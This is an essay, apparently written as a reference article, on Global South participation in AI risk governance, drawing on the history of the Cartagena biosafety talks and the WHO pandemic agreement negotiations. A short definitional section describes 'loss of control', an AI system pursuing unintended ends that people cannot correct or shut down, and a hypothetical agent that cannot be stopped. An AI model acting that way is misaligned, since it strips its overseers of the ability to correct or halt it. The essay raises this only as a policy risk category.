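# Global South participation in AI risk governance: lessons from the biosafety and pandemic treaty talks

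## The biosafety, pandemic and AI agreements in outline

Global South participation in AI risk governance is developing countries' involvement in making international rules against the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Few of them have had much say in AI rules so far, so there is little direct experience to learn from, but there is a good deal from related problems. African and Asian governments helped write a treaty on genetically modified organisms in the 1990s, pressed for new terms for sharing influenza viruses in the 2000s, and are still negotiating the last part of a pandemic treaty. Their record is evidence of what such countries can win in negotiations and of whether their participation makes agreements work better.

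### The biological agreements

The oldest of these agreements is the Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit on 5 June 1992 and took effect on 29 December 1993. The official text (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011) reaffirms that states have "sovereign rights over their own biological resources". The Convention's *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources* lets national governments decide who may have access to those resources, so a foreign company that wants to collect a medicinal plant in Kenya has to follow Kenyan law. This authority is limited by the parties' promise to try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. The Convention defines genetic material as material "of plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity, which is broad enough for a government to argue that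 a virus sample is its own resource. It is much less clear whether this definition covers a genetic sequence held as data. Nearly every state has joined the Convention, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it.

One of the Convention's aims is the fair sharing of what people gain from genetic resources. This is usually called benefit-sharing, and it means that those who supply a resource get a share of the products, money or knowledge that others make from it. Between states, that share may be cash, vaccines, a licence to manufacture vaccines, or training for the supplying country's scientists.

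The Convention's parties had also agreed to consider a further treaty on organisms altered by biotechnology, and states adopted the resulting Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety on 29 January 2000. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, it had 103 signatures when signing closed in June 2001, and it entered into force in September 2003. The full text is an annex to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000). The Protocol applies to living modified organisms, meaning living organisms with a new combination of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology. This includes genetically modified maize seed but not flour milled from the maize, which can no longer pass on its genes. Under the Protocol's central procedure, advance informed agreement, the exporter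 must notify the importing country and obtain its decision before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. Grain shipped for eating or processing comes under a lighter procedure. The negotiators had poorer importers in mind, citing in the preamble "the limited capabilities of many countries, particularly developing countries" to cope with the risks.

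The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026), from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, had 173 entries on 6 July 2026, including the European Union. It did not include the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia or Chile, which had all negotiated as grain exporters.

The Protocol rests on the precautionary approach, which permits action against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. The Protocol gives a country the right, but not the duty, to restrict or refuse imports of a modified organism even when scientists do not know enough about how it might affect the country's plants and animals. Some refused imports would have been harmless, and a government could also use safety as a pretext for keeping out a competitor's goods. Most disputes over precaution are about who should bear the loss when harmless goods are refused.

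Influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic have had their own rules since 2011, when the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, or PIP Framework. It does not cover seasonal influenza. Countries send samples of potential pandemic viruses to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. Vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts with WHO promising something in return, such as a share of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic. Companies that use the network also pay towards preparedness every year. The Framework is not a treaty and does not bind states, but the contracts bind the companies that sign them. Later negotiators borrowed this unusual arrangement.

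Those negotiators produced the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which extends the exchange from influenza to pathogens with pandemic potential in general. PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that a committee of the Assembly approved the text on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and that the full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. Only one earlier treaty, on tobacco control, was made under the same article of WHO's constitution. Governments explained their motive in the resolution and treaty text (WHO, 2025), where they declared themselves "deeply concerned by the inequities" that had kept COVID-19 products from reaching people in time. They also repeated, 33 years after Rio, that states have sovereign rights over their biological resources. The agreement's six guiding principles include equity and the use of the best available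 science, but not precaution.

The Pandemic Agreement centres on a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing, known as PABS. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), countries are to share pathogen samples and sequence information quickly and, "on an equal footing", to receive benefits. Sequence information is an organism's genetic code held as data, which a laboratory can use without the physical sample. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as they are produced. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The definition of a pandemic emergency includes an outbreak that has not yet spread widely but is at high risk of doing so, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, provided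 that it calls for coordinated international action.

The Pandemic Agreement is not yet binding. Negotiators left the definitions, terms and legal nature of PABS to an annex, and under the WHO resolution, governments cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly has adopted that annex. The Agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO. The working group was due to deliver the annex to the Assembly in May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), a notice from November, gives May 2027 as the governments' new target. Some basic questions remain open. In September 2026, governments were still consulting on whether to exclude influenza viruses from the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report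 for the advocacy organisation Third World Network. The Assembly has urged states to follow the Agreement's provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes before it is in force.

### What an AI risk agreement is

An AI risk agreement is a commitment between governments, binding or voluntary, to reduce severe harm from AI that could cross borders. It may address several kinds of danger:

- **Misuse.** Someone uses an AI model to do harm on purpose, for example to help build a biological weapon or to break into the computers that run a power grid.
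- **Loss of control.** An AI system pursues ends that its developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down.
- **Accidents that cross borders.** Nobody means any harm and people are still in charge, but a system fails in a way that spreads. If banks in forty countries relied on the same model, one flaw could hit all of them on the same morning.

Categories of AI risk can overlap. If a criminal releases an AI agent to attack one company, and the agent goes on to attack targets nobody chose and cannot be shut down, the incident involves both misuse and loss of control.

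A good deal of AI policy falls outside this definition. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman draws a similar line in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). He sees the gap in global rules as the absence of red lines, above all against AI that people could neither control nor contain. He thinks bias and unsafe products matter too, but that states can deal with them using their existing human rights and product liability law. Red lines are harder for a state to draw alone, because companies can move to more permissive countries and malicious users can hide their location.

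Most existing commitments are voluntary. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. In 2024 United Nations members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology. Chesterman notes that states committed themselves in the compact to bring their own digital legislation into line with international law by 2030, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. The main binding rules are the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is regional law, and a framework convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened for signature in the same year. Neither is a global agreement on the dangers listed above. About a hundred states belong to none of the seven voluntary initiatives that the United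 Nations counted as most important.

Separate talks on military AI have not been encouraging. Parties to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and an expert group has met every year since 2017. Chesterman observes that the more capable states were of fielding such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding limits. Voluntary commitments can still be worthwhile. Chesterman also notes that human rights law grew largely from commitments that many states joined and that at first required little of them.

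Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from very few places. At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind. Chesterman describes computing hardware, cloud services and model development as chokepoints controlled by a few firms in a few jurisdictions. Those firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments that host the firms or control their supplies keep some power over them, as the United States has shown by restricting exports of advanced chips. Other governments have far less power over them.

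| Date | Instrument | Subject | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1992 | Convention on Biological Diversity | Conservation, access to genetic resources, benefit-sharing | Binding; in force since December 1993 |
| January 2000 | Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety | Trade in living modified organisms | Binding; in force since September 2003; 173 parties |
| May 2011 | PIP Framework | Sharing of pandemic influenza viruses and benefits | Not binding on states; contracts bind manufacturers |
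| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Ethical principles for AI | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe framework convention on AI | AI, human rights and democracy | Treaty; binds only states that ratify |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Digital technology, including AI | Voluntary |
| May 2025 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Pandemic prevention, preparedness and response | Not yet open for signature; annex planned for May 2027 |

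### Judging an agreement

An agreement can have many members without being a success. Legitimacy means that those affected accept a body's or agreement's right to set rules. Tenants will mostly put up with a ban on late-night music, even if they voted against it, when a committee they elected made it. Many would ignore the same ban if one neighbour pinned it to the door, because they care who makes a rule and how.

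Effectiveness is how far an agreement changes behaviour and reduces the risk it was made to address. A new speed limit, for example, is effective if drivers slow down and fewer people are hurt. If everyone was already driving slowly, compliance will be perfect but the limit will have achieved nothing. Drivers may also slow down on that road while the crashes move to the next one, so that behaviour changes but the overall risk does not fall.

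Legitimacy may well make an agreement more effective, since people and governments obey more readily when they accept the rule-maker, but an agreement can have one without the other. The Cartagena Protocol has 173 parties, but several of the countries whose exports it was written to govern have not joined. An AI agreement between the United States and China alone might cover nearly all frontier developers while giving most of the people exposed to the risk no voice in it.

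### Why compare AI with seeds and viruses

Proposals for global AI institutions usually start from models other than the biosafety and pandemic agreements. The popular candidates Chesterman lists are the International Atomic Energy Agency, the European physics laboratory CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The case for adding the biosafety and pandemic agreements rests on how the problem is structured.

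In all of these fields, a few countries produce the technology or the remedy, but the risk is spread much more widely. A handful of exporters grew most of the modified crops when the Protocol was being negotiated, rich countries held much of the capacity to make COVID-19 vaccines, and frontier AI is more concentrated than either. Yet a modified seed may harm farmland in an importing country whose scientists had no part in developing it, a new virus reaches countries that make no vaccine, and a cyberattack carried out with an American or Chinese model may hit a hospital in Lagos or Dhaka. Chesterman's strongest argument for bringing more countries into AI rules is similar. He argues that, as with climate change and pandemics, a regime must be global to be effective.

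Governments in these fields also have to act before the science is settled, although they are uncertain about different things. Pandemics are known to kill, but no one knows which pathogen will cause the next one or when. With modified organisms, the parties to the Protocol disagreed with the exporters about whether there was a serious danger at all. AI combines a known danger with a disputed one, since criminals can already misuse it, but researchers disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is and how soon it could come. That probably puts AI nearer to biosafety than to pandemics, at least on how much proof a government should need before it restricts something.

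The main difference is that southern states have more bargaining power in the pandemic talks than in talks on AI. They hold pathogens that vaccine makers elsewhere need, but companies in other countries hold the frontier AI models.

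## How developing countries formed negotiating blocs

Developing countries wanted a biosafety treaty far more than the grain exporters did, but they had little to bargain with except their numbers. Those numbers could help only if the countries held a common position under pressure, which took them most of a decade to learn to do.

Much of this history comes from people who took part in the talks. Third World Network, which campaigned for a strict biosafety protocol, published most of the accounts from developing countries. The most detailed American account is by an official who thought a protocol unnecessary. The official record is a useful check on both.

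### Getting a protocol onto the agenda

Malaysia first raised biosafety in 1990 or 1991, while governments were negotiating the Convention on Biological Diversity. Chee Yoke Ling, who represented Third World Network at the talks, says in *Delayed, but better, Biosafety Protocol* that the idea met massive resistance, particularly from the United States. Malaysia and its supporters won a clause that committed the parties only to consider whether they needed a protocol.

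The American objection was partly about priorities. Pomerance (2000), who ran American policy on the talks at the State Department until 1999, explains it in *The Biosafety Protocol*. He writes that ten years of experience with modified organisms had given no reason to think them a significant threat to the environment, while invasive species were already doing severe damage. This was a fair point about where to spend money and attention, but it was weaker as evidence of safety, because a good record in Iowa does not show what modified maize will do in Mexico, where maize's wild relatives grow.

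Government experts met in Madrid in July 1995, and most delegations favoured international rules. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000), all the delegations wanted advance informed agreement and help for countries with few experts, but only some wanted rules on liability or on social and economic effects. Those two subjects would divide the delegations until the end of the talks. In November the parties to the Convention met in Jakarta and agreed to negotiate a protocol focused on organisms that cross borders.

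### The African draft

The first negotiating session, in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 1996, produced little written text. But the African Group, the African states negotiating as one bloc, asked Ethiopia to write a complete draft protocol. The bloc's leader was Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, a biologist who had represented Ethiopia in biodiversity talks since 1991. African delegates then met in Addis Ababa to review the draft.

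Bringing a full text was a good tactic. The working group took all the substantive provisions of its draft from governments' submissions and spent three of its six meetings assembling them, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000). A bloc with finished articles could present its wording from the start, rather than bring only general concerns and spend those meetings reacting to other governments' text.

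The African Group nearly broke up over South Africa, the first country on the continent to grow genetically modified crops commercially. Egziabher recounts in *Biosafety negotiations* that the country's all-white delegation came to Addis Ababa under a leader who used progressive language while steering every issue towards free trade in modified organisms. Many of the other African delegates wanted the South Africans excluded. Egziabher persuaded them to wait because he thought the leader would not dare to oppose an African position openly, knowing his own government would disapprove. The South African government eventually withdrew him.

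This account comes only from the side that won the dispute. At least its ending has some support from the African Centre for Biodiversity, a South African group critical of genetically modified crops, which wrote that the South African government surprised critics at Cartagena by understanding developing countries' concerns.

Other delegations complained that Africans had not written the African draft. Some credited Greenpeace and others Third World Network. Egziabher replied, "Nobody but we ourselves wrote our draft, though we benefited from many comments." He was qualified to write one, and none of the accounts offers evidence that somebody else did. But his statement is not independent evidence, especially since Third World Network published the denial.

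He openly acknowledges that the African Group depended on outsiders, and writes that it would not have functioned at all without friends. Third World Network helped to set up the review workshop. African telephone links were so poor that the Gaia Foundation, a charity in London, passed messages between African delegations. People who arrange meetings and carry messages can influence a position without drafting any of it, and these groups very likely did.

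The position was still an African one. Uganda's delegate told the closing session that the country supported precaution particularly because its own biosafety capacity was still low, which is a sensible reason for a government to have. On the exporters' side, Monsanto, DuPont and the U.S. Grains Council also sent observers to Cartagena. I am inclined to judge a bloc's independence by whether its governments stand by a position when they stand to lose something by it, and the African governments kept to theirs for more than three years.

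### The split among developing countries

The obvious basis for a wider alliance was the Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, which usually works with China. But its members could not agree on grain. In the summer of 1998 three of them, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, met Australia, Canada and the United States in Miami and formed a bloc of agricultural exporters. Environmental treaties usually need consensus, so six determined countries could block one. Pomerance regards the bloc's formation as the most important strategic event of the negotiation.

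The Miami Group would accept advance informed agreement for planting seed but wanted to exempt commodities, meaning grain and other crops shipped for food, animal feed or processing. Commodities made up most of what its members sold. Argentina was poorer than Canada, but on this question its interests were closer to Canada's than to Ethiopia's.

According to Third World Network, most of the remaining developing countries regrouped at Cartagena as the Like-Minded Group, which included China. The group had more than 100 members, and Egziabher became its chief spokesperson. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008* (2008) notes that Mexico and South Korea instead joined the Compromise Group with Japan, Norway and Switzerland, and that New Zealand and Singapore joined later. The other two blocs were the European Union and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe.

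The split within the G77 remained amicable. After the final vote by acclamation in Montreal, Argentina's delegate thanked the Like-Minded Group for being willing to understand her country's situation.

### The collapse in Cartagena

Governments had meant to finish negotiating in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but delegates arrived with a draft containing more than 670 square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The chair of the working group, Veit Koester of Denmark, tried to rescue the talks with a compromise text that left commodities out of advance informed agreement. In an angry commentary written soon afterwards, Egziabher accused Koester of going out of his way to appease the Miami Group. He also criticized the Europeans, writing in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations* that they often sound like the Like-Minded Group but usually react like the exporters.

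Colombia's environment minister, Juan Mayr, then took over and put ten negotiators in a small group, four of them from the Like-Minded Group. Egziabher recalls that the European and Miami negotiators were closing a deal with each other and did not think he was following it. He told them that the deal was worthless unless he joined it, and they had to admit that he was right. The talks required consensus, so he could veto a deal just as the exporters could.

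The Like-Minded Group's last offer shows that it cared most about requiring advance informed agreement before the first shipment of every living modified organism, though an importing country could waive the procedure for commodities. In return, the group offered to give up its position on ten other matters, including an article on liability and the coverage of products made from modified organisms. The Miami Group refused this offer and a European proposal to put off the question of commodities until the treaty was in force. Mayr suspended the meeting at five in the morning on 24 February.

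The American case against the Like-Minded proposal was that it would burden the food trade without protecting anyone. Pomerance makes several arguments:

- Governments could already refuse imports under their own laws.
- A treaty would not help a country to police a porous border.
- Running the system would take money and staff that poor countries lacked, and delays could make it harder for them to obtain food.
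- Developing countries would probably grow and export modified crops themselves one day, and would then have to carry the exporter's obligations.

He also describes a system under which each shipment of grain might have needed a permit. The proposal in the official record covers only the first movement of an organism. The fear of repeated permits had some basis, because Egziabher wanted importers to keep the right to demand the procedure again for later shipments, but the two sides were partly arguing about different systems.

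On commodities, Egziabher answered, "A seed is a seed." A farmer who buys imported maize to eat can plant some of it, regardless of the shipping documents. Pomerance's points about staff and borders have held up better than his claim that governments needed no treaty. The treaty mattered most to governments with few scientists and no biosafety law, because without it they had a right to refuse imports only in theory.

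### Agreement in Montreal

The exporters' position weakened over the next eleven months, mostly because European consumers were turning against modified food. European governments had also stopped approving new modified crops. Late in 1999 Canada and Japan proposed that the World Trade Organization (WTO) take up biotechnology, and the United States sought trade rules for it there. This would have moved the argument to a body built to keep trade open. Developing countries objected, as did several European environment ministers who flew to the WTO's meeting in Seattle, and the plan failed. Chee believes that this helped the biosafety talks, but American participants have doubted that it had much direct effect.

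The Like-Minded Group reopened the question of scope in Vienna in September 1999. Each bloc spoke through two spokespersons at a round table. The Cartagena draft had exempted medicines, laboratory organisms and organisms in transit from all but two or three articles. Egziabher's group pointed out that the article on the meeting of the parties was not one of those that still applied, so governments could never discuss these organisms under the treaty. Delegates spent a messy day trying to list which articles should apply to what, and gave up. By Egziabher's account, everyone then grudgingly accepted that the organisms should be exempt only from advance informed agreement.

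The final text is slightly less generous than that. It covers modified organisms in transit and in laboratories but exempts them from advance informed agreement, and it does not apply at all to the movement of human medicines that other international agreements or organisations deal with.

When formal talks resumed in Montreal in January 2000, delegates from Ethiopia, the Philippines and Iran took turns speaking for the Like-Minded Group. The group stayed united on precaution, and most other delegations agreed with it. By the last evening, only the labelling of grain was unresolved. SUNS's *Biosafety Talks End on Mixed Note* (2000), an article in a bulletin published by Third World Network, reports that Egziabher gathered his group at the front of the hall and explained that the Miami Group would accept only a statement that a shipment "may contain" modified organisms. Every other bloc had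 agreed. If the Like-Minded Group refused, there would be no protocol. The delegate of Antigua and Barbuda called the clause unacceptable but said he would not block consensus, and nobody else objected. Governments adopted the Protocol shortly before five in the morning on 29 January.

### What the Like-Minded Group won and lost

| Issue | What the Like-Minded Group wanted | What the Protocol contains | Result |
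|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Coverage of all living modified organisms | Coverage of all that may harm biodiversity, with an exemption for many human medicines | Mostly won |
| Commodities | Advance informed agreement before the first shipment, unless the importer waives it | A separate procedure: governments post their approvals online and importers decide under their own rules | Mostly lost |
| Precaution | A working rule for import decisions | A right to decide on imports despite scientific uncertainty, for both seeds and commodities | Won |
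| Trade rules | No subordination to the WTO | Preamble clauses that preserve existing obligations but deny any subordination | Left ambiguous |
| Labelling | Clear identification of modified grain | "May contain" wording, with details to follow within two years of entry into force | Lost for the time being |
| Socio-economic considerations | Broad coverage, including early warning for commodities that may lose their market | A right to consider effects that arise from harm to biodiversity, within other international obligations | Diluted |
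| Liability | An article with strict liability | A promise to work out rules later | Deferred |

The clearest win for developing countries was on precaution, though they shared it with the Europeans, who wanted much the same thing. The Miami Group had proposed in writing to delete the paragraph on scientific uncertainty from the rules for import decisions, but the other four blocs kept it and secured a matching paragraph for commodities.

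The Protocol's clauses on trade satisfied all sides. Pomerance reads them as a guarantee that the Protocol leaves WTO rights and obligations unchanged. SUNS stresses that they are only in the preamble, where they carry much less weight, but also warns that a WTO panel could still strike down an importer's restrictions. Negotiators often reach agreement by using wording that both sides can cite, leaving others to settle what it means.

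The group was concerned about social and economic effects in cases such as a country that depends on selling vanilla and loses its customers when a factory starts making the flavour with engineered microbes. The Protocol does not help that country, because the lost income is unrelated to harm to plants or animals and so falls outside the clause on such effects.

The group's biggest loss was on commodities. In Cartagena it had offered ten concessions to get them included in advance informed agreement, but in Montreal the exporters kept them out. Importers instead got information about which crops other governments had approved, and confirmation that they could apply their own rules.

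Both sides nevertheless preferred the Montreal outcome to the deal on offer in Cartagena. Egziabher thought his group had won more than he had expected, and Pomerance called the result far superior to anything seriously considered a year earlier. The Like-Minded Group's unity deserves some of the credit, because refusing a poor deal in 1999 kept a better one possible. The group was also lucky that European opinion moved in its favour during the delay, since there might otherwise have been no better deal.

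Governments took another decade to agree on liability rules. The Protocol required the parties to begin work on them at their first meeting and to try to finish within four years. That meeting took place in 2004, but negotiators were still at work in 2008. Governments adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress in October 2010, and it took effect in March 2018.

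The supplementary protocol works mainly through national authorities. If a modified plant spreads and significantly damages biodiversity, the authority must require the operator, meaning whoever controls the organism, to contain and repair the damage. If the operator does nothing, the authority can do the work itself and recover the cost. Many developing countries had wanted international rules based on strict liability, which would have let victims sue for compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The supplementary protocol leaves such claims largely to each country's own law, so a farmer who loses a buyer because modified pollen has reached the crop still depends on the national courts.

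### Blocs in the pandemic talks

African governments already had a basis for negotiating as a bloc in the pandemic treaty talks. WHO divides its members into six regions, and African diplomats in Geneva were used to agreeing on joint statements before its meetings. But WHO's African region has 47 members, while Egypt, Morocco, Sudan and several others belong to its Eastern Mediterranean region, so a position for the whole continent required agreement between countries in two WHO regions.

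The Group for Equity formed during the pandemic treaty talks. Its members, developing countries from several regions including Indonesia and Malaysia, demanded that fair access to vaccines and other products be mandatory. Some African states belonged to both this group and the Africa Group and could carry proposals between them. Both blocs have pressed for contracts that would bind drug companies using shared pathogens.

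No equivalent of the Miami Group has split developing countries in these talks, although one could. India, China, Brazil and Indonesia all make vaccines, so their companies could have to hand over part of their production under the new system. So far these governments have mostly negotiated as countries that were short of vaccines, or feared they would be, rather than as sellers. The memory of COVID-19 probably helps keep developing countries united. The annex will test that unity once it sets figures and duties for particular manufacturers.

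### Is there a bloc on AI?

The G77 speaks for developing countries on AI, mainly at the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* from CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. The Dialogue is a place for discussion and has no treaty text for a bloc to negotiate.

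In Geneva the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wanted permanent programmes to build skills and institutions, voluntary financing for them, practical partnerships and better coordination within the United Nations. Two months earlier the Group of 77 (2026) had asked for technology transfer on fair terms and better access to data, computing power and foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. It also criticised measures that restrict the flow of technology. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries' governments, added a request for benefit-sharing in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

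The G77 has a common position on AI, but it is mostly about gaining access to AI and hardly about restraining it. In May the group said that voluntary approaches were not enough for systemic risks, but the harms it then named were discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and exclusion. Neither of its two statements proposes limits on frontier models or mentions losing control of them. Uruguay delivered both statements. In the 1998 biosafety talks, it had left the rest of the G77 to join the grain exporters.

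Africa has the strongest regional basis for a bloc. Ministers endorsed the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy as non-binding guidance that could be a step toward a binding regional agreement. The strategy groups risks into four classes: environmental damage, failures such as bias and breaches of privacy, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The environmental class reflects Africa's experience of mining and oil spills, and distinguishes the strategy from the European Union's law.

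In April 2025, at a summit in Rwanda, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Its supporters propose a $60 billion fund for infrastructure and new companies. The members agreed on wanting investment, which is easier than agreeing on who must give something up. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026) describes a further meeting meant to help shape a collective African voice.

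After Aarhus, African governments wrote a treaty text and defended it together, but they have not yet done the same for AI. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that they will keep negotiating individually with the dominant regulatory blocs unless they adopt a binding common framework based on the continental strategy.

Asia has no common position. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide in February 2024, aimed largely at companies that design or use AI. Okolo and Raji report that it sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk by how much human oversight they need. Unlike European law, it has no category for systems too dangerous to allow. ASEAN's members range from Singapore, which does a great deal of AI research, to Laos and Cambodia, and Okolo and Raji expect those differences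 to make even the guide hard to carry out.

India wants to develop AI itself, and its capabilities are growing. It hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, and its November 2025 guidelines rely mainly on existing law. It therefore has reason to ask for cheaper chips and more influence, and to be wary of international limits that would take effect just as its companies were catching up.

China already builds AI models. Its ambassador told the Geneva meeting that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance and that the focus should be on building capacity, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides. Many African and Asian governments would agree with that. It is also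 the position one would expect from a country that has models to sell, when its American rival would like to stop others from buying them.

The G77's alliance with China therefore has a weakness that resembles the old dispute over grain. Suppose a proposed rule required developers to notify other governments, and show them their safety tests, before releasing a powerful open-weight model. Bangladesh and Kenya would gain information and give up nothing. Chinese companies would have to do the work and might have to delay their releases, and Indian companies could expect the same before long. China's interests would then be closer to those of the United States than to Kenya's, just as Argentina's were closer to Canada's in the grain dispute. The demand for capacity and technology avoids this problem, which may be one reason the G77 keeps to it.

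Governments that only use AI might not support the rule either. An importer of modified maize could usually refuse a shipment and buy ordinary maize instead. But the AI models that poor countries can most easily use are the cheap open ones that worry some safety researchers. A government that hopes to run its clinics or tax office on a free Chinese model may see any delay as another barrier put up by richer countries.

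Southern civil society has gone further than southern governments, asking for restrictions on AI that the G77 has not taken up. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, has called for agreed red lines and for discussion of moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*. It has also joined a statement, published by the African digital rights organisation CIPESA (2026), that criticises both American and Chinese companies. In the biosafety talks, by contrast, campaigners wanted much the same treaty as the Like-Minded Group, and their help made the bloc stronger.

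If a southern bloc for risk rules forms, the African Group is probably the most likely place for it to start. No African country builds frontier models, so none would have a reason to leave the bloc to protect its exports, and the African Union gives its members a forum for agreeing on a text. African countries would still need an ally among the countries that build AI, as the Like-Minded Group needed Europe.

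## Seats, speaking rights and delegation size

A bloc with an agreed position still needs enough people in the room to defend it, and in Cartagena the Like-Minded Group had too few. In *The 'Cartagena/Vienna setting'*, Chee recalls that the group had one spokesperson for more than 100 countries, while the Miami Group had one for six.

Partly because the Like-Minded Group had agreed to speak with one voice, one delegate had to argue on behalf of most of the developing world, often against European and Miami Group speakers who agreed with each other. Chee writes that such delegates sometimes seemed to be on trial. They had to keep explaining why they wanted a strong protocol, while their opponents could make statements with little substance.

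Juan Mayr changed the number of speakers for each group when he took over the talks. He set up a contact group, a small closed meeting that tries to settle a disputed point on everyone's behalf. He gave the Like-Minded Group four speakers in it, the Miami Group two, and the European Union, Central and Eastern Europe, the Compromise Group, and Central America and the Caribbean one each.

Mayr's rule limited each speaker to two advisers, so the Like-Minded Group could have twelve people in the room and the Miami Group six. This limit may have mattered more than the Like-Minded Group's extra speakers, because the American delegation alone was often larger than all the delegations of a developing region combined.

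Extra speakers did not keep the talks in Cartagena from collapsing, since one speaker can block consensus as well as four can. They are more useful earlier in the negotiations, when somebody has to notice what a clause would do, draft an alternative and talk to the other blocs during the break.

### The Vienna setting

Mayr spent the next months preparing a different kind of meeting. In July 1999 he promised to send his correspondence and minutes to every government, including those he had not consulted in person. The blocs then met in Vienna from 15 to 19 September, and the format they used there became known as the Vienna setting. It worked like this:

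1. For two days each bloc met on its own. The European and Miami governments already met often between sessions, but the Like-Minded Group had never had the chance.
2. On the third day the blocs talked to one another informally, to find out where there was room to move.
3. Mayr chaired round-table talks on the last two days. Delegates usually sit by country in alphabetical order, but here they sat by bloc, with advisers behind their spokespersons. In the Like-Minded Group, delegates from each region sat behind that region's advisers, so a delegate with an objection could pass it forward before the spokesperson replied.
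4. At the start of each session every chief spokesperson drew a coloured ball from a bag, and the colours set the speaking order. Mayr went round the table in that order and questioned anyone whose position was unclear.
5. The blocs discussed concepts and left the wording of disputed articles for later.

The blocs drew lots for speaking order, using coloured balls or, in Montreal, where the organisers could not find any, teddy bears. This meant that no bloc could arrange to speak last, after hearing everybody else. It also gave every bloc a turn on every subject, so others would notice if a bloc stayed silent.

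Chee describes the new numbers of speakers in Cartagena as a turning point towards fairer representation. Representation looks less clearly fair when measured by members per speaker, because in Vienna every bloc, whatever its size, had one chief spokesperson and one alternate.

| Meeting | Like-Minded Group | Miami Group |
|---|---|---|
| Cartagena, at first | 1 speaker for more than 100 countries | 1 speaker for 6 countries |
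| Cartagena, Mayr's contact group | 4 speakers, each for more than 25 countries | 2 speakers, each for 3 countries |
| Vienna round table | 2 speakers, each for more than 50 countries | 2 speakers, each for 3 countries |

The Miami Group's advantage in speakers per country fell from about 17 to 1 to about 8 to 1 in the contact group, then returned to 17 to 1 in Vienna. The real gap was smaller, because the Like-Minded Group's chief spokesperson could also call on two colleagues from each of its three regions. The round table went better than the contact group even though developing countries did not have a larger share of the speakers. Having time to prepare together and members close enough to consult probably helped them more.

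The blocs left Vienna agreeing on basic concepts for commodities and for the treaty's relation to trade rules, which was more than they had managed in Cartagena, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000). But European opinion was turning against genetically modified food in the same months, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from the format. Chee credits the format with exposing the exporters' commercial motives, but concedes that powerful interests "still won the day in many ways".

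### Remaining inequalities in Montreal

After Cartagena, any government could attend the contact groups. Campaigners and companies also gained access to the talks. In Vienna they listened over loudspeakers in an overflow room, and in Montreal they and the press could sit in on the plenary sessions.

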